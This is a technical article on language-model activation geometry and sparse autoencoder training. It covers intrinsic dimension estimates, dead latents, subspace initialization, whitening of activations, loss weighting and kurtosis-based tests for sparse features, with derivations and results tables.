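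In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) applied GRIDE to five models, each with about 7 billion parameters and activations of 4,096 coordinates. They used the last token's activation from each of 10,000 short passages, and repeated this for several samples from three text collections. The estimated dimension was in the tens at most layers. In four models it rose to a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20 of 32; in OPT-6.7B, the peak ran from layer 17 to layer 23. Shuffling the words before sampling the passages lowered the estimates in the middle layers, so the peak depends on the structure of the text.

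Later studies found similar profiles. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) replicated the peak with TwoNN on six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and found that longer inputs tended to have higher maximum dimensions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) covered smaller models and used every token instead of only the last.

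| Model | Coordinates | Peak, TwoNN | Peak, MLE | Final layer, MLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

These figures come from only about 1,800 activations per layer. Nearest-neighbour methods need dense samples, because neighbours that are far apart may lie on different parts of a curved surface.

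The estimate also depends on how many samples share a word. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B, using 10,000 samples of each and the 64th and 128th neighbours. Nouns had the higher estimate at nearly every layer, but the noun samples covered more than 2,600 different words and the preposition samples only about 43. When both groups had 25 words with 400 samples per word, prepositions had the higher estimate.

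The two estimates differ because activations for the same word tend to cluster. Each preposition in the first comparison had over 200 samples on average, so a sample's 128 nearest neighbours could all be the same word in other contexts. Each noun had only about four samples, so nearly all of a sample's neighbours were other words. The preposition estimate therefore measured variation within a word, while the noun estimate measured variation between words. If $N$ samples are divided equally among the words and the estimate uses $k$ neighbours, the shift from one to the other begins at $N/k$ different words, or about 78 here. Osman and colleagues confirmed this rule in eight models. The peak in the middle layers appeared both below and above this threshold, so vocabulary alone does not explain it.

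Schulte and Rügamer (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. They show that the estimates fall far below the true dimension when that dimension is high. They also prove that a layer cannot raise the true dimension if it is a Lipschitz map, meaning it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. They argue that nearly all network layers meet this condition, yet the estimates rise through the early layers. For language models, the true dimension is zero at every layer, because finite token sequences can produce only a countable set of separate points.

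The proof concerns the limit of vanishingly small distances, whereas an estimate describes the data at the distances between sampled points. A long, thin ribbon is two-dimensional, but it looks like a line if its width is much smaller than the spacing of the samples. Stretching it sideways makes it look two-dimensional. An estimate can therefore rise because the data changed shape, even if the true dimension stayed the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates rose and fell across layers together with the entropy of the eigenvalue spectrum, from which effective rank is calculated.

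Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) found in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* that intrinsic dimension reflected semantic aspects of how sentences combine words, while linear dimension reflected superficial aspects.

An estimate of about 20 is not enough to tell whether the activations are sparse sums, as SAE training assumes, or come from a smooth curved surface. In the earlier example of 50 active features out of 10,000, the activations fill 1,000 linear dimensions, but the true dimension around each activation is only 50 if the coefficients vary continuously. A smooth surface could have the same two dimensions.

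### How concentrated variance kills latents

When variance is concentrated in very few directions, latents can be dead under TopK even after centring. For a centred activation, the input to latent $i$ has variance $w_i^\top C w_i$, where $w_i$ is the encoder direction and $C$ is the covariance matrix. This is an average of the variances along the principal components, weighted by the squared alignment of $w_i$ with each. The latents' inputs therefore have similar variances when the components do, but when a few components dominate, the latents aligned with them have much larger inputs than the others.

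In the extreme case, all the variance lies along one component. If $t$ is a token's position along it, the input to latent $i$ is $w_{i1}t$, where $w_{i1}$ is the latent's weight on that component. The $k$ latents with the largest weights fire whenever $t$ is positive, and the $k$ with the most negative weights fire whenever $t$ is negative. With $k = 64$ and 8,192 latents, only 128 can ever fire and the other 98.4% are dead, even though every latent's input is positive on some tokens.

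This example also shows why the variance of a latent's input does not fully predict whether the latent is dead. If a latent's input rises and falls with that of a stronger latent, it never exceeds the stronger latent's input, even if its variance is large. A latent with less variance can remain active if its input peaks on different tokens.

Simon and colleagues found that four of the 4,096 principal components in Evo1, a genomic model, hold 99% of the variance. Centring reduced the share of dead latents at initialisation from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. The median variance of the inputs to surviving latents was 2.9 times that of the inputs to dead latents.

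Simon and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from 19 models that centring alone is likely to be insufficient if the effective rank is below about 2% of the number of coordinates. They list one layer per model, usually the one with the most dead latents after centring. Eleven of these layers had an effective rank above 2%, and centring left at most 1% of latents dead in each. Of the eight layers below 2%, five still had between 21% and 73% dead latents after centring, but the other three had 2.3% or fewer. Researchers who find a low effective rank should therefore count dead latents after centring to check whether it was enough.

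The threshold applies to effective ranks calculated from eigenvalues after LayerNorm and is not comparable with those calculated from singular values. All the ordinary language models in the sample are far above it. The lowest, ModernBERT-Large, has an effective rank of 20%.

Attention outputs seem to cause problems for SAEs at much higher effective ranks. Wang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Llama-3.1-8B and counted a latent as dead if it did not fire on any of 10 million tokens.

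| Layer and site | Effective rank (of 4,096) | Dead, 32 active | Dead, 64 active | Dead, 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 15, attention output | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
| 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
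| 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Attention outputs had more dead latents in every comparison, but effective rank cannot be the only cause. The three residual streams have nearly the same effective rank, yet with 32 active latents, the share of dead latents ranges from 0.3% to 46% across them. The activations' mean offset may also contribute. Wang and colleagues centred the activations to measure effective rank, but their SAEs started with all biases at zero and so had to learn any offset during training. They describe the relationship between effective rank and dead latents as a strong correlation and leave the causal mechanism open.

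### Active Subspace Initialization

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy that changes only the SAE's starting weights. Active Subspace Initialization places all the latents' directions in the part of the space with the most variance:

1. Centre a batch of activations and compute their principal components.
2. Keep the first $d_{\text{init}}$ components as the columns of a matrix $V$. Wang and colleagues usually keep 768 of 4,096.
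3. Draw random decoder directions $d_i$ and replace each with its projection onto these components, $VV^\top d_i$.
4. Set each encoder direction equal to the corresponding decoder direction.

The activations and the loss stay the same, and training can move the directions out of the subspace. The first table below gives results for the attention output of layer 15, averaged over three runs with 32,768 latents, of which 50 were active.

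| Method | Dead latents | Share of variance not reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 16,144 | 33.4% |
| TopK with AuxK | 55 | 32.2% |
| TopK with Active Subspace Initialization | 4 | 31.7% |

Any $d_{\text{init}}$ between 256 and 2,048 worked well. Projecting the directions onto a random subspace instead made the results worse, so the benefit comes from choosing high-variance directions. The additional live latents seem as interpretable as the others. In a blind rating of 50 latents from each SAE, 31 from the new method and 30 from the standard one showed a clear pattern with at most two exceptions.

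In SAEs with about a million latents, the new initialisation alone left more dead latents than AuxK did but gave better reconstructions. Wang and colleagues reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1% by combining the initialisation with SparseAdam, a variant of the Adam optimiser. Adam bases each update partly on a running average of past gradients. If a latent has not fired for a long time, this average is out of date, and the next update can be large enough to silence the latent again. SparseAdam leaves a latent's weights and running averages unchanged until it receives a new gradient.

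The method has little effect on residual streams, where the variance is spread over most directions. It also works poorly when training starts with many active latents and gradually reduces the number, because the directions drift out of the chosen subspace during the early phase. For such schedules, Wang and colleagues recommend training on only the leading principal components until the number of active latents reaches its target, then training on the full space.

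$d_{\text{init}}$ is hard to choose when variance is extremely concentrated. Simon and colleagues found that the usual 768 components barely helped on the worst layers, because one or two components still dominated the subspace. On Evo1, only $d_{\text{init}}=1$ or 2 gave few dead latents, but the whole dictionary then starts on a line or in a plane. Whitening, which equalises the variances in the data themselves, left no dead latents at initialisation on any of these layers.

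## Whitening the activations

Centring and constant scaling leave the covariance spectrum as uneven as before. Whitening flattens it by removing all correlations and giving every direction a variance of 1. Olshausen and Field's filter whitened photographs, except at the finest scales. None of the laboratory recipes compared earlier whitens activations.

### The procedure

1. Average a sample of $n$ activations to get $\mu$, and subtract $\mu$ from each of them.
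2. Compute the covariance matrix, $C=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum (x-\mu)(x-\mu)^\top$.
3. Find its eigenvectors and eigenvalues, $C=V\Lambda V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are the principal components, and the diagonal of $\Lambda$ holds their variances $\lambda_j$.
4. Project each activation onto the components and divide by the standard deviations:

$$y=T(x-\mu),\qquad T=(\Lambda+\varepsilon I)^{-1/2}V^\top .$$

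5. Pass $y$ through the SAE to get $\hat y$, and undo the change of coordinates:

$$\hat x=\mu+T^{-1}\hat y,\qquad T^{-1}=V(\Lambda+\varepsilon I)^{1/2}.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by a variance close to zero. The same value must be used in $T$ and $T^{-1}$, or applying one after the other won't recover the original activation. The sample should leave out massive activations, which can dominate the covariance.

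The whitening matrix $T$ can be folded into the weights of the trained SAE. If a latent has encoder direction $w_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ in whitened coordinates, the corresponding directions for raw activations are $T^\top w_i$ and $T^{-1}d_i$. Angles between directions differ in the two coordinate systems, so a cosine similarity between two latents means little without specifying the system used to compute it.

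### PCA, ZCA and partial whitening

The matrix $T$ is one of many that whiten the data. Feucht (2026), in *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, derives them all from one factorisation. If $C=AA^\top$, then $A^{-1}$ is a whitening matrix. Replacing $A$ with $AR$, for any rotation $R$, leaves the product unchanged, so the covariance does not determine the rotation. The procedure above is PCA whitening, whose coordinates are the principal components. ZCA whitening adds a rotation back to the original axes, which gives $T=V\Lambda^{-1/2}V^\top=C^{-1/2}$ when $\varepsilon$ is zero. Cholesky whitening uses a triangular $A$.

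In the earlier example with dictionary directions $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, PCA whitening sends the directions to $(0.71,0.71)$ and $(0.71,-0.71)$, while ZCA whitening sends them to $(0.95,-0.32)$ and $(0.32,0.95)$. ZCA keeps both directions closer to where they started, but the angle between them is 90° after either transformation.

An SAE should learn much the same thing from both versions, because rotating the data only rotates the best dictionary. The optimiser can make a small difference, since Adam scales each weight's update separately and its path therefore depends on the axes.

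Partial whitening makes the variances more equal but not identical. It multiplies component $j$ by $\lambda_j^{-\alpha/2}$, which leaves a variance of $\lambda_j^{1-\alpha}$. An exponent $\alpha$ of 0 only centres the data, and an exponent of 1 whitens them fully. If the largest variance is a million times the smallest, an exponent of 0.6 reduces the ratio to about 250.

Simon and colleagues tried a range of whitening exponents on layer 14 of the genomic model Evo1, where centring alone left 73% of latents dead at initialisation. This share fell steadily as the exponent rose, reaching zero at about 0.6. Z-scoring the coordinates instead still left 49% dead, because the coordinates stayed correlated and so the variance stayed concentrated. The SAEs were untrained, so these results show that partial whitening can prevent dead latents at initialisation, but not that it produces a better dictionary.

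Dead latents at initialisation are a weak reason to whiten a language model's residual stream, because centring alone removed all of them in the layers that Simon and colleagues list for GPT-2, Pythia and ModernBERT.

### What whitening does to the dictionary

The classical argument for whitening is that it makes the true directions perpendicular. Suppose that activations are exact sums, $x-\mu=Ds$, and that the coefficients in $s$ are uncorrelated and have unit variance. The covariance is then $C=DD^\top$. Whitening turns the dictionary into $A=TD$, and with $\varepsilon=0$,

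$$AA^\top=TDD^\top T^\top=TCT^\top=I.$$

If $D$ is square, with as many directions as dimensions, $AA^\top=I$ implies $A^\top A=I$. The entries of $A^\top A$ are the dot products between the whitened directions, so each whitened direction has unit length and is perpendicular to the others. In the two-direction example, whitening changes the cosine similarity between the directions from 0.6 to 0.

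Whitening makes the learning problem much easier because only a rotation remains unknown. In 768 dimensions, a rotation has 294,528 free parameters, compared with 589,824 entries in an arbitrary dictionary. When the directions are perpendicular, a single pass through a ReLU encoder can also find the exact best code. Learning still has to use heavy tails to determine the rotation, since the variance is now the same in every direction.

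SAE dictionaries are usually overcomplete, so $D$ has $m$ columns and only $d<m$ rows. The whitened dictionary $A$ still satisfies $AA^\top=I$, which makes its columns a tight frame, but $A^\top A$ is now an $m\times m$ matrix of rank $d$ and cannot be the identity. Independent coefficients of unit variance therefore still produce equal variance in every direction, but the columns need not be orthogonal to one another.

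Whitening doesn't guarantee that an overcomplete dictionary is well separated. In two dimensions, three directions of length 0.82 at 120° to one another form a tight frame. One direction of length 1 along the horizontal axis and two identical directions of length 0.71 along the vertical axis also form a tight frame. Both dictionaries produce perfectly white data, but two features in the second are indistinguishable.

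It may not have much overlap to remove, either. If all the whitened directions have the same length, their average squared cosine similarity is

$$\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)},$$

which is the lowest value possible for $m$ directions in $d$ dimensions. With 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the square root of this average is 0.030. Random directions already achieve 0.032. Whitening can help more when the features crowd around a few shared directions, since it spreads them out.

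An overcomplete dictionary also breaks the link between errors in the activation and errors in the code. If $\hat s$ is an estimate of the coefficients, the squared error of the whitened reconstruction is

$$\|A(s-\hat s)\|_2^2=(s-\hat s)^\top A^\top A\,(s-\hat s).$$

For a square dictionary with perpendicular directions, this equals $\|s-\hat s\|_2^2$, so a good reconstruction requires the right coefficients. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the coefficients can be wrong along 9,000 dimensions without affecting the reconstruction, so recovering them has to depend on sparsity instead. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) analyses this gap between reconstructing an activation and recovering its features, and finds that it vanishes when the features are extremely sparse.

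Correlated features weaken the argument further. If two concepts tend to occur together, whitening compensates for their correlation as well as for the overlap between their directions, so the directions do not become perpendicular even in a square dictionary. Unequal variances do not cause this problem, because rescaling the dictionary directions accounts for them.

### Where to measure the error

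A researcher who whitens the activations must also decide whether the training loss compares $y$ with $\hat y$ or $x$ with $\hat x$. Let $e_j$ be the error along principal component $j$ in the original units. The two choices are

$$\|y-\hat y\|_2^2=\sum_j\frac{e_j^2}{\lambda_j+\varepsilon},\qquad \|x-\hat x\|_2^2=\sum_j e_j^2 .$$

When reconstruction error is measured in whitened coordinates, missing a weak component completely adds as much error as missing a strong one. Measuring error this way amounts to assuming, in the probability model behind the SAE loss, that the noise has the same covariance as the activations. If the whitening is undone before the error is measured, the result is the ordinary reconstruction error, and strong components matter more.

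When an autoencoder is trained with an L1 penalty, whitening also changes the penalty for using a latent. The table compares two components with variances of 100 and 1, assuming decoder directions of unit length. Each entry gives the value for the strong component, then the weak one.

| Training data and error | Squared error removed by one standard deviation | L1 cost | Error removed per unit of L1 cost |
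|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 100 and 1 | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 |
| Whitened activations, error after undoing | 100 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 100 and 1 |
| Whitened activations, error in whitened coordinates | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Undoing the whitening before measuring the error favours strong components even more than ordinary training does, because they keep their large effect on the error while the penalty for describing them falls.

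TopK has no L1 penalty, but whitening still changes which latents it selects. When decoder directions have unit length, TopK keeps the $k$ contributions that are longest in whitened coordinates. A contribution of one standard deviation along the weak component ranks equally with one along the strong component, although it removes only a hundredth as much error in the original units. Some of the $k$ selected latents can therefore represent weak directions, even if the loss uses the original units.

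Simon and colleagues describe whitening as reweighting the loss so that directions with 1,000 times more variance count the same as the rest. This is true when errors are measured in whitened coordinates. They add that the high-variance directions may contain more of the structure worth decomposing, which is a reason to prefer a gentler method.

In the main experiment on whitening, *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) report using the other arrangement, applying the sparsity penalty in whitened coordinates and undoing the whitening before computing the reconstruction error. But they also write that their method gives equal importance to all directions, and suggest that it spends capacity on noise. For their ReLU SAEs, this explanation fits an error measured in whitened coordinates better than the loss they describe.

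### Results on SAEBench

Sarawatula and Klindt trained SAEs on activations from layer 8 of Pythia-160M (768 coordinates) and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B (2,304 coordinates). The dictionaries had 16,384 or 65,536 latents. The ReLU SAEs used L1 weights of 0.012, 0.02 and 0.06, and the TopK SAEs used 80 or 160 active latents. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, in the same order with and without whitening.

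Two models, two widths and five sparsity settings make 20 combinations, so training each one twice gives 40 SAEs. Sarawatula and Klindt instead report 40 configurations, 24 for ReLU and 16 for TopK, each trained both ways. They probably counted individual SAEs, in which case the averages below come from 12 ReLU pairs and 8 TopK pairs.

They scored the SAEs on SAEBench, a standard suite of tests. Its loss score measures how well the model predicts the next token from reconstructed activations, where 1 means it predicts as well as with the original activations. Sparse probing measures the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the one best latent, averaged over 35 yes-or-no tasks. Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting 20 latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant attribute, such as gender when it should predict profession. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether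 deleting the latents for one class harms detection of only that class.

| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss score | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

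Sparse probing improved by about 7% for both ReLU and TopK SAEs, which makes it the most convincing gain. Sarawatula and Klindt also list improvements of 54% in spurious correlation removal and 372% in targeted probe perturbation among their contributions, but these hold only for ReLU, and neither measure changed significantly for TopK. The 372% is a rise from 0.021 to 0.098, which is still below the 0.141 that TopK SAEs scored without whitening.

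Sarawatula and Klindt attribute the difference to how ReLU and TopK SAEs enforce sparsity. A ReLU SAE can spread a concept over several latents of different strengths, and they think whitening helps it organise these latents. A TopK SAE discards the weaker latents.

A simpler explanation is that whitening changed how sparse the ReLU SAEs were. The ReLU SAEs in each pair had the same L1 weight, but whitening changes the units of the latents, so the same weight can produce a different number of active latents. TopK fixes that number, and whitening improved TopK SAEs little or not at all on these two measures. Comparing ReLU SAEs at equal L0 would separate the effect of whitening from that of sparsity.

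Whitening made reconstructions worse by similar amounts for ReLU and TopK autoencoders. Explained variance fell by about 5%, so the unexplained share rose by 22% for ReLU and 26% for TopK. The loss score fell by less than 3%, but its shortfall from 1 more than doubled for ReLU and more than tripled for TopK. A researcher looking for latents that match labelled concepts might accept this, but someone who substitutes reconstructions into the language model has more reason to object.

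Sarawatula and Klindt support these results with a two-dimensional theory. They mixed two sparse sources through a $2\times2$ dictionary and evaluated all pairs of 1,024 angles, which gave over a million candidate dictionaries. Without whitening, the dictionary with the sparsest codes was not the true one, but after whitening, those with the sparsest codes were also the most accurate. They conclude that whitening makes the search smoother and directs it towards the true dictionary.

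But a $2\times2$ dictionary is square, so whitening makes its directions perpendicular. Sarawatula and Klindt's SAEs had between 7 and 85 times as many latents as dimensions, and they leave the analysis of high-dimensional activations to future work. They also tested only one middle layer in each model, so the results may not apply to layers with a very different spectrum.

### Errors in the estimated covariance

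To estimate the covariance, Sarawatula and Klindt used 20,480 activations for Pythia-160M and 32,768 for Gemma-2-2B. These samples are small for the number of dimensions. If $n$ independent samples have a true variance of 1 in each of $d$ directions, the eigenvalues of the measured covariance spread over approximately

$$\left(1-\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2\quad\text{to}\quad\left(1+\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2 .$$

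For Gemma-2-2B, $d/n=2{,}304/32{,}768=0.070$, whose square root is 0.265. The measured variances therefore range from about 0.54 to 1.60, although the true variances are all equal. For Pythia-160M, the range is 0.65 to 1.42.

Whitening then corrects for differences in variance that exist only in the sample, dividing the direction with the lowest sample variance by $\sqrt{0.54}$ and the one with the highest by $\sqrt{1.60}$. The sample comes out perfectly white, but new activations put through the same transformation have variances from 0.62 to 1.85, a threefold range. The error is likely to be larger for real activations, because they can have heavy tails and because neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent.

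More data solves the problem cheaply. With 3.8 million samples, the measured variances in 2,304 dimensions would lie within 5% of the truth. That is less than 1% of the tokens on which these SAEs trained, and the covariance can be accumulated batch by batch without storing the activations. When data are scarce, one can instead shrink the estimate towards equal variances by replacing $C$ with

$$(1-\rho)\,C+\rho\,\bar\lambda I,$$

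where $\bar\lambda$ is the average variance and $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1. This raises the smallest measured variances and lowers the largest.

A whitening matrix should be tested on activations outside the sample used to compute it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) includes such a test for models of one, two and four layers, though it uses whitening for a sampling algorithm rather than an SAE. Whitening made the variances of the coordinates much more even on held-out activations from eight kinds of input. A full test would also compute the held-out covariance between coordinates, since coordinates with equal variance can still be correlated.

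### Amplified noise

Even with a perfect covariance estimate, whitening magnifies the low-variance components. Suppose a component has a variance of 0.011, of which 0.001 is signal and 0.01 is noise. In the raw activations, this component barely affects the loss. After whitening, it has a variance of 1, and 91% of that is noise. Some latents may then fit the noise.

Discarding the weak components would avoid this, but they are not necessarily noise. Wang and colleagues found that language models use nearly all the components of their residual streams, and activations have no pixel grid from which we could tell which components are unreliable.

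A larger $\varepsilon$ is a gentler remedy. After whitening, component $j$ has a variance of

$$\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\varepsilon},$$

which is close to 1 when $\lambda_j$ is much larger than $\varepsilon$ and close to 0 when it is much smaller. Partial whitening also limits the amplification, without a cut-off at any particular variance. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest combining whitening with a denoising method.

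*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* separately tests whitening on four language models, with $\varepsilon$ set to a ten-thousandth of the largest variance. The TopK SAEs had four times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, and 64 were active on each input. The table gives the share of variance left unexplained, measured in the original units and averaged over three runs. In all four models, massive activations put most of the variance in the first principal component, so the table also gives the error outside that component.

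| Model | All directions, standard | All directions, whitened | Outside first component, standard | Outside first component, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.43% | 0.49% | 13.7% | 13.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91% | 0.95% | 22.1% | 21.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04% | 0.10% | 32.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.4% | 4.9% | 19.8% | 20.0% |

The total error rose in every model, consistent with the fall in explained variance on SAEBench. Outside the first component, the error fell substantially only in Qwen-2.5-7B. The next-token prediction loss fell from 2.505 to 2.465 in Qwen-2.5-7B, rose slightly in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, and hardly changed in Gemma-2-2B.

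The result for Qwen-2.5-7B provides little evidence about equalising the whole spectrum, because the model's first component is so strong that $\varepsilon$ was about 300 times the average variance of the others. Whitening therefore multiplied nearly all the other components by the same constant, which preserved their relative variances, and reduced the first component's share of the variance from 99.9% to roughly 8%. Removing the first component before training and adding it back to the reconstruction gave almost the same error as whitening on the remaining components, 20.2%. In a model with one dominant direction, this simpler method achieves most of what whitening does, and it also lowered the total error.

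This test measured reconstruction and prediction loss, but not whether whitened latents match concepts better. The evidence that whitening improves the latents still comes mainly from Sarawatula and Klindt's experiment, and SAEBench scores are an imperfect guide to a dictionary's quality.

### Weighting errors by their effect

Variance only roughly indicates how much a direction matters to the language model, because some low-variance directions influence the output more than high-variance ones do. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) objects that ordinary distance gives equal weight to all 4,096 directions of a residual stream, although most of them have no effect on the model's behaviour. Most directions may indeed have no effect near any one activation, but Wang and colleagues' result suggests that nearly all of them matter for some tokens.

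A better-founded weighting starts from the change in the model's predictions. Let $\pi$ be the list of next-token probabilities that follow from an activation. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities, with respect to that activation. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, give the matrix

$$G=J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^\top\big)J,$$

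which measures distances between activations by the difference in the predictions that they produce. For a small reconstruction error $e=x-\hat x$, the resulting change in the predictions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is approximately $\frac12 e^\top Ge$.

If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, an error that changes the difference between their logits by $\delta$ incurs a penalty of $\frac12p(1-p)\delta^2$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p=0.99$, so the same logit change is penalized about 25 times more when the tokens are equally likely than when one is nearly certain. A single whitening matrix can't account for this difference because $G$ varies from token to token.

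Zaher and colleagues use this matrix to explain why squared error may be the wrong objective for an SAE, but they don't compute it. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) tests the approximation on a TopK SAE trained on layer 12 of Pythia-410M. Across 303 trials, each deleting one active latent, the change in the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.997 with $\frac12 e^\top Ge$, where $e$ is the change in the activation. The correlation with the size of the latent's activation was 0.896. So the formula predicts the effect of small edits very well, at least for this SAE, but the trials don't show that training on it would produce a better dictionary.

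One can also train the autoencoder by running each reconstruction through the rest of the model and penalising the change in the model's predictions. Sarawatula and Klindt propose this as a way to restore the loss score, which whitening worsens. It requires a pass through the remaining layers at every training step. It also doesn't penalise errors that leave the predictions unchanged, so the reconstruction may drift away from the original activation.

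Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, weights errors by their effect on linear readouts, which predict some quantity from the activation. The aim is that a readout fitted to the reconstructions should give the same predictions as one fitted to the original activations. Each readout is a ridge regression, which penalises large weights. If a reconstruction keeps only some of the principal components, the cost of leaving out component $j$ is

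$$\left(\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\rho}\right)^2,$$

where $\rho$ is now the strength of the ridge penalty. This is the square of the variance that remains after whitening with $\varepsilon=\rho$. With $\rho=1$, components with variances of 100, 1 and 0.01 cost 0.98, 0.25 and 0.0001. Strong components count almost equally, as in whitened coordinates, but very weak ones count for almost nothing, so the measure does not reward the reconstruction of faint noise.

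Like whitening, this measure does not determine the rotation of the reconstructions. Refitted readouts make the same predictions after all the reconstructions are rotated, but the language model's later layers cannot adapt to the rotation. Deshpande therefore adds the measure to the ordinary squared error instead of using the measure alone.

On activations after the eighth block of GPT-2 small, the combined loss reduced the distortion of readouts by 10.6 to 11.4% in three pairs of SAEs and very slightly lowered the squared error. The average effect on the model's predictions was no worse than with ordinary training, but the SAEs trained with the combined loss did worse on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right person's name. In a pair of SAEs trained on a Pythia model, the combined loss did not improve classifiers that use only a few latents, so preserving more information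 in the reconstruction did not make single latents correspond better to concepts.

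## Testing for heavy tails

Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so only differences in the shape of the distribution can then reveal a dictionary. Sparse features should appear as directions with heavier tails. The usual test is to project a sample of activations onto a direction and compute the excess kurtosis of the projections across tokens.

The result of a test for heavy tails depends on the direction onto which the activations are projected. A researcher can project onto the coordinate axes, random directions, principal components, the directions of a trained SAE, or directions found by independent component analysis (ICA). Sparse data can look Gaussian along most directions, and data with no sparse features can look heavy-tailed along every direction.

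### Sparse features along random directions

Suppose activations are sums of $m$ features with random unit directions $d_i$. Each feature is on with a small probability $p$, independently of the others, and always has the same strength when on. Each feature's coefficient then has an excess kurtosis of about $1/p$. Projecting an activation onto a unit vector $v$ gives a weighted sum of these coefficients, with weights $c_i=v\cdot d_i$.

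The variances of independent variables add up, and so do their fourth cumulants, where the fourth cumulant is the excess kurtosis times the squared variance. The excess kurtosis of the projection is therefore

$$K(v)\approx\frac1p\cdot\frac{\sum_i c_i^4}{\left(\sum_i c_i^2\right)^2}.$$

For a random $v$ in $d$ dimensions, the weights are approximately Gaussian with variance $1/d$, so $c_i^2$ averages $1/d$ and $c_i^4$ averages $3/d^2$. This gives

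$$K\approx\frac1p\cdot\frac{3m/d^2}{(m/d)^2}=\frac{3}{mp}=\frac{3}{L_0},$$

because $mp$ is the average number of active features. The number of dimensions cancels.

Suppose a model has 36,864 features in 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma-2-2B, and each feature is active on 0.1% of tokens. About 37 features are then active at a time, so the excess kurtosis along a random direction is about 0.08, although each feature's coefficient has an excess kurtosis of about 1,000.

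Even the direction of a true feature has much lighter tails than its coefficient. Along $d_1$, the first feature has a weight of 1, but the other features together contribute $m/d=16$ times as much variance. The excess kurtosis is then about

$$\frac{1/p}{(1+m/d)^2}=\frac{1000}{17^2}\approx3.5 .$$

The table varies the number of features while keeping 37 of them active per token.

| Features in 2,304 dimensions | Each active on | Excess kurtosis, random direction | Excess kurtosis, feature direction |
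|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 1.6% of tokens | 0.07 | 14 |
| 36,864 | 0.1% | 0.08 | 3.5 |
| 147,456 | 0.025% | 0.08 | 1.0 |

Features may therefore be sparse even when projections are nearly Gaussian. If the dictionary is large enough, even projections onto a direction that exactly matches a feature have only moderately heavy tails. Features are easier to detect when their strength varies. If each feature's strength is exponentially distributed when it is on, the values in the middle row rise about sixfold, to 0.5 and 21.

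Detecting a small excess kurtosis requires a large sample. The standard error of the excess kurtosis of $n$ independent Gaussian values is about $\sqrt{24/n}$, which is 0.05 for 10,000 tokens and 0.005 for a million. Neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent, so the real error is larger.

Principal components don't solve the problem. In this example, all directions have nearly equal variance, so the principal components of a sample are close to random directions. In a real model, the first component may point towards the massive activations. If one token in 64 has a large value along it and the rest are near zero, the excess kurtosis is 59. With one such token in 1,024, it is about 1,020, so the result mostly reflects the context length the researcher chose.

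### Heavy tails without sparse features

To see how heavy the tails from differing token norms can be, take a round Gaussian cloud and stretch 1% of the tokens to ten times their length. The squared scale $v$ is 1 for 99% of tokens and 100 for the rest, so $\mathbb E[v]=1.99$ and $\mathbb E[v^2]=100.99$. The formula for Gaussian scale mixtures gives an excess kurtosis of

$$\frac{3\,\mathbb E[v^2]}{(\mathbb E[v])^2}-3=\frac{3\times100.99}{1.99^2}-3\approx76.5-3=73.5$$

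along every direction. (Some authors and software report kurtosis without subtracting 3, which would be 76.5 here.) The cloud contains no features at all, yet its tails are far heavier than those of a true feature in the example above.

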